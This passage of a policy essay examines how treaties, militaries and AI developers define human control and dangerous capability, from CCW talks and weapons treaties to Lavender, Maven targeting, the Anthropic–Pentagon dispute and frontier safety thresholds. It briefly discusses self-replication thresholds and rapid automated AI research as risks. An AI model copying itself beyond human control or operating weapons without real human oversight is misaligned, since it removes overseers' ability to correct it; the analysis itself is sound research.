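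The wording partly supports them. From 2023 to 2026 the expert group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". Its new task is to write the instrument itself. A binding protocol remains possible, and the two-year limit is much shorter than the five years the United States proposed. The talks also still include every major military power, and supporters would probably have lost those powers' participation by walking out.

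But the Swiss were defending a conference they had chaired, and the improvement depends on what happens in 2028. The group must agree on the text by consensus, and the parties must then decide by consensus whether it will be binding. Russia or the United States could block agreement at either stage. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

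The compromise looks reasonable if Russian or American policy might change by 2028. If not, supporters have given up two years for a text they could have written without Russia or the United States.

### Blinding lasers: consensus and a number

Parties to the same convention have agreed on a ban by consensus before, adopting a protocol in October 1995 against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The protocol defines permanent blindness partly as visual acuity of less than 20/200 on the Snellen scale, measured using both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read a letter that a person with normal sight can read from 200 feet.

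The number defines how badly a laser must injure someone's sight, but a laser's legality depends on whether it was "specifically designed" to blind, as at least one of its combat functions. An eye test can't establish the designers' purpose. The protocol also exempts blinding as an incidental effect of legitimate military use, so an army may aim a laser at a tank's optical sights even if it could blind the gunner. Rangefinders and laser-guided bombs, which armed forces valued much more than blinding weapons, remained legal.

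The United States had been the leading opponent of a ban, but the Pentagon announced shortly before the conference that it would not use lasers designed to blind permanently. After that, the negotiators could settle on a definition. It seems unlikely that the United States changed its policy because the definition set a threshold of 20/200 vision.

Consensus brought in the main military powers, and the United States, Russia and China are all parties today. In return, supporters accepted a narrow ban. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer these weapons, but not to make or keep them.

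### Landmines: a stricter ban without the largest armies

Precise rules do not necessarily satisfy people who disagree about what the rules should achieve. The landmine rules are an example. In May 1996 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus on new numerical restrictions. Anti-personnel mines had to contain metal equivalent to 8 grams of iron so that detectors could find them. For mines outside marked and guarded areas, no more than one in ten could fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand could still work after 120 days.

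An engineer could test a mine against these limits. Many governments still found the limits inadequate, because armies could keep laying ordinary long-lived mines inside marked areas. In October 1996 Canada invited states to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997, and 122 of them signed one in Ottawa that December.

The states that negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997 adopted rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula, and withdrew its proposals when it couldn't win enough support. Under the consensus rule, it could have held up the treaty until the other states accepted its changes.

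The majority also tightened the definition. The CCW rules of 1996 covered mines "primarily designed" to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. The Ottawa treaty dropped "primarily", so a government can't escape the ban by arguing that a mine has some other main purpose. Parties still disagree about whether this definition covers anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person might set them off.

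The Ottawa treaty forbids states to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to the campaign's own researchers. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland knew exactly what the treaty forbade, but recently left because they feared a Russian attack and wanted the option of using the mines.

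### Cluster munitions: closing an open phrase

A cluster munition scatters many small bombs, called submunitions, over an area. Some fail to explode and later kill civilians. States at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2006 couldn't agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing states to Oslo the following February. Forty-six governments promised there to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" by the end of 2008.

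"Unacceptable harm" was at least as open as "meaningful human control". It could have covered every cluster munition or only the oldest and least reliable ones. Governments that wanted to keep certain models argued that the harm from those was acceptable, but the negotiations still produced a definition within 15 months.

Under the convention they adopted in Dublin in May 2008, a cluster munition is one that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. A munition escapes the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

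- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each submunition can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if that mechanism fails.

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell carries two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles, and it falls outside the ban in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The American CBU-105 bomb releases forty such warheads and is prohibited. Under the convention, a weapon's ability to find its own target counts in its favour, because one warhead that hits a tank endangers civilians less than hundreds scattered around it. Article 36's school bus example involved a weapon of this type.

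Some governments had wanted to exempt submunitions with a low failure rate. Supporters of an Israeli submunition with a self-destruct device expected it to fail less than one time in a hundred, but researchers in Lebanon after the 2006 war found that about one in ten had failed. This made a test based on failure rates much less attractive, and the negotiators based the exemption on features that an inspector can see or count.

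The rules at the Dublin conference also allowed a two-thirds vote, but the delegates adopted the text without one. The non-members again include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, along with Brazil, one of the seven states that now want a protocol on autonomous weapons. Lithuania withdrew in 2025. Russia and Ukraine, neither a member, have used cluster munitions extensively since 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine.

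CCW members tried again in 2011, with a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions produced before 1980. The cutoff was clear, and the United States supported the draft. But about 50 states rejected it, many of which had joined the 2008 convention and feared that a weaker rule would make newer cluster munitions seem acceptable. So governments that want strict rules use the veto too.

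### What three treaties can show

The cluster munitions case is the strongest evidence that the open term alone did not cause the stalemate. States began with an undefined phrase and defined it after committing to a ban. The 2011 draft and the 1996 mine rules suggest that precision is not enough either, because governments can reject a clear rule, or adopt it and still want a different one.

All three treaties contain definitions, but they are a small sample made up only of successes. They can't show whether the definitions caused the agreement or agreement made the definitions possible. The order of events, at least for lasers and cluster munitions, suggests that the political decision came first.

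An inspector can also count and weigh the submunitions in a cluster munition, but human control of an autonomous weapon depends partly on a person's understanding of the attack, which is not part of the weapon. The same autonomous weapon may be under adequate control over an empty sea but not over a town. Negotiators could still set numerical limits on the area and duration of a search, or ban weapons that target people, but they would find it much harder to define the whole of human control by a weapon's features.

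The weapons also differ in military value. Armed forces gave up blinding lasers before they depended on them, and many of the states that gave up mines and cluster munitions had concluded they could fight without them. Autonomy, by contrast, is becoming more useful as enemies jam drones' radio links. A treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would leave out some of the governments most likely to use autonomous weapons on a large scale.

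Such a treaty could still be worth having. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute expects autonomous weapons to spread to individuals, criminals and armed groups, because some are easy to buy or build. A ban on transfers and a shared stigma might slow that spread even if the largest armies did not join. However, stigma works best when people can recognise the banned weapon. People can recognise a landmine in a photograph, but a banned drone may differ from a permitted one only in its software.

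### The General Assembly as a way out

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no state can veto its resolutions. It can open treaty negotiations under rules that allow voting, or adopt a finished treaty and invite states to sign.

States have adopted other weapons treaties by vote rather than by consensus. Two conferences on an arms trade treaty required consensus and failed, the second in March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The Assembly also voted in December 2016 to open negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban, which 122 states adopted the following July. No state that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

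The votes on autonomous weapons also showed broad support, but the 2025 resolution did not open negotiations. The Assembly's disarmament committee passed it on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The comparable vote in October 2026 drew 163 in favour. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" and only encouraged states to hold further exchanges. Stop Killer Robots found it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect the majority's wish to launch negotiations.

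The modest content probably helps to explain the large majority. A government that wants to keep the talks in Geneva, where the military powers take part, can vote for a resolution that supports those talks but might abstain on one that moved them to New York. The 130 states that the campaign counts as supporters of a binding instrument are about two thirds of the UN's 193 members. That would be plenty to pass a resolution starting negotiations if they all voted for it, but nobody has yet put one to a vote.

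Supporters can't follow the arms trade treaty's path exactly, because its text was essentially finished when the consensus conference failed. The expert group's report is a set of elements, and Russia and the United States weakened it on the last day. A conference under the General Assembly would probably go back to an earlier draft, perhaps the November 2024 version that would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human judgement and control.

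It would then have to decide what that phrase requires, and Austria and Czechia, for example, interpret it differently. Under a two-thirds rule, neither could stop the other from writing its view into the treaty, but either could refuse to sign.

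## What armed forces did while the term stayed open

Armed forces kept building and using weapons with autonomous functions throughout the Geneva talks. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that using these weapons sets a working standard for human control when the law doesn't. If they are right, crews, trainers and engineers will have settled much of what counts as control before negotiators define it.

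### How use becomes a standard

*Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) defines a norm as a standard of appropriateness. It distinguishes fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, such as respect for human rights, from procedural norms, which concern what works, such as the most efficient way to run a missile battery. Most scholars had studied how fundamental norms emerge from public debate. Bode and Huelss think procedural norms can emerge from practice, without debate.

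An army gives a machine one more task because the machine is faster. It trains its crews around the new division of labour, other armies buy the same kind of system, and after some years soldiers regard the smaller human role as normal. The systems already in use then determine what counts as "appropriate" human control. Bode and Huelss warned that this happens out of public view and may make binding rules harder to agree on.

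The main evidence comes from air defence systems, which at least 89 armed forces use. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 such systems and examined four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They found that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the system to passively supervising it. The operator's remaining job was small but extremely hard, because it required noticing very quickly when the computer was wrong.

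In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a returning British Tornado jet. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. An Iranian commander said afterwards that the operator had ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors.

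Bode and Watts conclude that an operator must understand how the system picks targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's assessment. An operator with ten seconds has little time to question it.

However, not all of these disasters show machines displacing people. Iranian investigators blamed the 2020 disaster partly on the crew's failure to realign a radar after moving it. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. The passengers might have survived if the crew had trusted the computer more. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system work less well, for example in ship self-defence.

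The evidence is also skewed, because researchers know most about the days when something went wrong. Bode explains in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* that such crises often led more people to speak up and produced more reports.

### Whether practice shows what people accept

Practice shows what armies do, which may differ from what anyone thinks is right. Most drivers sometimes exceed the speed limit, but few would say that this has changed the limit.

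Bode and Watts answer this partly by defining a norm as what a particular group treats as suitable in a particular context, whether or not the rest of the world agrees. They add that the accidents led to some tactical changes but no fundamental reassessment, which they read as tacit acceptance. According to the summary of the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode*, diplomats at the Geneva talks also validated the emerging standard without examining its content, by mostly ignoring it and occasionally endorsing it.

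Diplomats' open arguments are better evidence of approval than their silence, which may only mean that they hadn't thought about air defence. The United States cited Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot in 2018 when it defended flexible wording. In September 2026, Singapore objected to constant human control and Czechia objected to a cap on engagements, both because of missile defence. All three used existing practice as a reason for a looser rule. This supports a narrower claim than Bode's, because a government can want an exception for shooting down missiles without wanting the same standard for attacks on people.

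Armed forces can also make a rule ineffective without establishing a new one. Bode and Huelss (2017) mention the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War. A 1936 agreement required submarines to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it, but navies on both sides ignored it. The rule remained formally in force, but nobody was punished for breaking it. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, but did not count this towards his sentence, because Britain and the United States had fought in much the same way.

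### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts a drone's link to its pilot just before it reaches the target. Many drones therefore carry software that steers them over the last stretch, once the pilot has picked out a vehicle on the video feed and locked on. At 100 km/h, the final kilometre takes 36 seconds. The gain in successful strikes gives an army little reason to wait for a treaty. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that the software raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

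A person still chooses the target, so these drones fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. It is less clear whether other drones choose their own targets. The Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout drone told New Scientist in 2023 that it had carried out some attacks without human oversight, but manufacturers have an interest in making such claims. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* says that people usually approve strikes by loitering munitions, although some appear able to attack without approval.

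The best-known case from Gaza is Lavender, a system that rated how likely people there were to belong to an armed group but was not itself an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews about it with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that an internal check had found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If both figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked around 3,700 people.

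The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't check either account. If the officers are right, approving a target was close to pressing the fire button that Article 36 described in 2013, but the Geneva drafts would not cover this practice, because a person chose to attack each target.

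The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. The Washington Post reported that the system, which included Anthropic's AI model Claude, proposed and ranked hundreds of targets. The American commander said that people would always make the final decisions, and that with AI, work that once took hours or days now took seconds.

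American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The average isn't a measure of how long anyone spent on a target, since many people worked in parallel and had probably prepared some targets long before. On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people by Iran's count. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry blamed outdated intelligence about the site. It is unclear whether AI contributed to the mistake.

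### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 21 November 2012, when Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter signed Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense's updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon considered the update "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

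The directive does not define "appropriate", but some of its requirements are fairly concrete. For example, a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or ask the operator for further input. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems (2020)* distinguishes control that engineers build into a weapon from the "finger on the button" control of a person who can stop it. The directive relies heavily on the first kind. The loitering munition in the earlier example could satisfy the directive even if its radio link failed, because it searches a fixed square and destroys itself after 30 minutes.

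The directive also requires two senior reviews of an autonomous weapon. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. Before the armed forces field it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. If later changes to its algorithms, targets or missions make the weapon "substantially" different from the approved one, it must go through both reviews again.

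The Pentagon exempts several kinds of weapon from this review. One exemption covers systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. It applies to much of what Bode and Watts studied. This exemption may be the clearest support for the practice argument, because the Pentagon wrote into policy that an existing way of operating weapons needs no special scrutiny.

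### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline, 3 September, fell during the expert group's final session in Geneva. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives few details of what should change, beyond calling for AI systems that "respect the chain of command".

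The memorandum does define "controllability", as the ability to monitor a system's operation and its results and to "take corrective action". Diplomats in Geneva have not managed to define "meaningful human control". On a strict reading, the memorandum's definition is quite demanding, because nobody can monitor or correct a munition whose link the enemy has jammed. But it doesn't specify who must monitor, or whether the correction has to come before the strike.

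A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision. He asked what would protect soldiers and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' use of judgement. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

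No revised directive had appeared in public by early December, three months after the deadline. *Law at the Speed of AI (2026)*, a paper from November, still describes American policy using the 2023 wording. This is weak evidence that that wording remains in force, because the paper could be out of date. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so part of the new policy may be secret.

The Pentagon has been quicker to set up new forces. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots, citing the war in Ukraine as a reason (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial capability. The command's mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Internal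 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Bode and Huelss would class these aims as procedural norms.

Fewer people work on oversight. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April. The division doesn't conduct the senior weapons reviews. But under the directive, its parent office is supposed to help turn the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI into requirements that engineers can test, and "appropriate" will stay vague until somebody does that.

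### The wording in company contracts

In 2026 the argument about human control moved into contracts for AI models. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon barred two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

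Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that day that they might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous ones. He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital. So much of the dispute was about who decides when the technology is ready.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days and published an excerpt in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement allows use for "all lawful purposes" but adds a limit on autonomous weapons.

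| Text | Operative words | Who interprets them |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The Pentagon |
| Anthropic's contracts | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | Both parties, though Anthropic could object to a use it thought barred |
| The Pentagon's demand | "Any lawful use" | The Pentagon's lawyers in the first instance |
| OpenAI's agreement | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy "requires human control" | The Pentagon writes the policy, and OpenAI can end the contract over a breach |

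OpenAI's limit applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive requires human *judgment*, and American officials have argued for years in Geneva that judgment and control differ. They also deny that existing law contains a general requirement of human control. Read literally, the clause might therefore never apply to an autonomous weapon that had passed the Pentagon's review. A court might well read the clause more broadly, since the parties presumably meant it to have some effect, but the wording gives the Pentagon a strong argument for the literal reading.

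OpenAI maintained that a later change of policy would not loosen the limit, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when the parties signed it. The excerpt does cite the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. If OpenAI is right, the 2023 wording could still apply under its contract after the directive is no longer in force.

The company also relied on practical limits. It would run its own safety filters and supply its models only through the cloud, which makes them hard to use in a drone that has lost its connection. NSPM-11 has since directed agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of" an AI system on which the armed forces depend. A filter that blocks a request prevents a use, so the company's filters are hard to reconcile with that directive.

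The national security memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, and it allows agencies to grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026) describes the order somewhat more broadly, as applying to companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

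### The case in court

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged this in the federal appeals court in Washington and lost by two votes to one on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion.

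In August, a federal court in California had reached a different result about a parallel designation under another law. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case. Anthropic argued that the Washington court's ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports.

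Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would mainly concern procurement law and the secretary's powers, so the judges could decide the case without saying what "lethal autonomous warfare" means.

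## How developers define a dangerous capability

A developer chooses the wording of its own safety framework alone, whereas Anthropic and the Pentagon both had to accept the contract terms they fought over. Under the Seoul commitments of May 2024, the developer also decides which risks are "intolerable". According to Freshfields, the signatories promised to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A footnote to the commitments let companies define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimated risk or other factors, but called for thresholds that make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed them.

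The leading developers mostly based their thresholds on capabilities rather than risk because they can test what a model does. The risk that someone will build a biological weapon with a model's help depends partly on how many people want to and what equipment they can get, which a developer can't measure. A capability threshold is therefore a stand-in for the risk, and somebody still has to decide how capable a model must be before the risk becomes intolerable.

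### Three thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each contain a threshold for help with biological weapons. Companies revise these documents often, so the date of each version matters. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. The table paraphrases each threshold and italicises the words that need judgement to apply.

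| Framework | A model crosses the threshold if it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | can *significantly* help people with *basic* technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons with *serious potential* for *catastrophic* damage |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High" level) | can give *meaningful* counterfactual assistance to novices with a *basic relevant* technical background, *enabling* them to create known biological or chemical threats |
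| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | gives *uplift* to people with *low to medium* resources in *reference class* scenarios, adding *expected harm* on a *severe* scale |

"Counterfactual assistance" and "uplift" both mean help beyond what the person would have had without the model. None of the three thresholds quantifies that help.

For example, suppose a model raises a biology graduate's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Her chance has doubled, but she will still almost certainly fail. Google DeepMind's wording emphasizes expected harm, which also depends on how many people try and how bad a success would be. If 50 people try and one success would kill a million, the extra chance adds 50,000 expected deaths. If nobody tries, it adds none. Whether the model is judged harmless or intolerable could therefore depend on a guess about how many people will try.

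The companies also differ on what they compare a model with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A fixed date lets a developer detect small gains that add up over several models. If it instead compared each model with an internet that already included the previous one, it might never find a significant difference. Anthropic's threshold in the table has no stated baseline.

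Anthropic's second threshold, for novel weapons, is much more specific. It covers models that could replace a scarce expert on a well-resourced team, and footnotes explain most of the vague words. "Well-resourced" means, for example, having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The "small number" of experts who could otherwise do the job is in the hundreds. The harm is at least comparable to that of COVID-19, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A developer can evidently make a threshold much clearer without defining it perfectly. But Anthropic chose to use "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning throughout the policy, rather than adopt a statutory definition.

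### From a threshold to a test

To apply a threshold, a developer needs a threat model, which is an account of who might cause the harm, how, and what stops them now. If an attacker mainly lacks knowledge of published methods, testing an AI model with written questions can measure much of the danger. If the attacker lacks laboratory skill or materials, the AI model could answer every question correctly and still be of little use to her.

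The developer then turns the threat model into an evaluation. Sets of written questions are cheap, long planning tasks and probing by outside specialists cost more, and uplift trials are among the most expensive. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and a comparison group attempts it without. A 60 per cent success rate with the model is alarming if the comparison group's rate is 10 per cent, but not if it is 55 per cent.

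Finally, somebody has to decide whether the result counts as "significant". At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether it is adequate. The officer also interprets the policy and approves releases. An employee of the company being judged therefore applies the rules and also helps to write them, by proposing changes that the company's board has to approve.

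### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, although it had not concluded that the model needed them. The threshold at the time covered models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Among other evaluations, Anthropic ran an uplift trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group could use only the internet. Other groups also had one of two new Claude models with its safeguards removed. The results were:

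| Group | Average score | Ratio to comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.7 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.5 |

Anthropic's risk model suggested that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, while a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Claude Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range. But the groups were small, and the scores of 25 and 63 per cent each had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. True scores of 20 and 70 per cent would also fit the data and would give a ratio of 3.5.

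Anthropic announced that it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. It applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution and kept studying the question. Sonnet 4, whose score was further from the line, kept the ordinary safeguards.

The burden of proof explains this outcome better than the word "significantly" does. Since October 2024 the policy had required an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, so uncertainty favoured more safeguards. If Anthropic had instead needed proof that the model was dangerous, the same ratio of 2.5 would have justified doing nothing. In Geneva, where any objection stops a proposal, uncertainty about what "control" means has mostly helped governments that want no new rule.

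The test assessed written plans, and someone who writes a better plan may still be unable to build a weapon. The figures of 2.8 and 5 came from a simple model of economic damage that Anthropic had chosen. Caution also required a fairly small sacrifice, because the company could still sell the model from the first day. The case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if its only safe option had been to withhold a finished product.

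Two other developers, each with its own wording for the threshold, also acted that summer before they were sure a model had crossed it. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having crossed the "High" threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August Google DeepMind reported that a version of Gemini 2.5 had reached an early-warning level, which the company sets below its threshold.

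### Moving the line

Companies can change their thresholds as well as interpret them. Under Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help would trigger stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic made this ability a "checkpoint", which would prompt more evaluation but not automatically require the safeguards. It said that the abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not warrant those safeguards.

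Anthropic may well have been right, since it had set the first threshold with little evidence. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned that its threshold was too low or finds it inconvenient.

The same revision loosened several fixed requirements. Anthropic no longer had to specify its evaluations in advance or keep a sixfold buffer, measured in computing power, between its tests and the next threshold. The interval between comprehensive assessments rose from three months to six. Anthropic argued that fixed tests go out of date and may miss new dangers. That is reasonable, but outsiders can check a test most easily when it is fixed in advance.

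Yet this revision also introduced the affirmative case, which led to Anthropic's caution in May 2025. The flexible wording made it easier for Anthropic both to act on weak evidence of danger and to relax requirements it thought unhelpful.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if capabilities far outstripped safety research, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic still commits to keeping at least its existing protections at the biological and chemical thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But Anthropic has turned its requirement for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely into a recommendation to the industry. A company can therefore weaken what it must do when a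 model crosses a threshold without changing its definition of a dangerous capability.

### A threshold with a number: AI doing AI research

Developers also worry about models that automate AI research, because capabilities might then improve faster than people can test them or build safeguards. One of the two ways to meet this threshold in Anthropic's policy is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.

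The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research, and not extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
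- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

"Twice the rate" means two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, the gain in one year is 81-fold (9 × 9).

This is much harder than doubling each researcher's output. If computing power still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, three years' worth of improvement at the old pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so speeding up their own work helps only partly. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, labour has to speed up by the square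 of that, about four to nine times. She thinks sustaining the pace may now take a tenfold speed-up, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner.

Two people could agree that AI has "doubled" research at a company and mean very different things. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets a higher bar than Anthropic's for the more serious of its two levels in this area. One test is whether a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that had doubled its pace would not meet that test but could still meet Anthropic's.

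Anthropic has also had to decide whether its threshold covers AI that only offsets a slowdown. If progress would otherwise have fallen by half because new ideas became harder to find, AI could restore the old pace. Progress would then be twice as fast as without AI, but no faster than before. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the policy to exclude this case, because the trend might continue without accelerating. The exclusion fits Anthropic's aim of detecting AI that improves AI in an accelerating loop, but it also means that a company could owe half its progress to AI without meeting the threshold. In the change log, Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

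### What METR measured

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below double, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still called a speed-up of more than double "plausible".

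METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated that one indicator in it implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Nobody can measure research progress accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the number makes the threshold look more precise than the evidence can support.

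The fullest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on released and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

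Their main public measure was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The result depends a good deal on how one uses the index.

| Calculation | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
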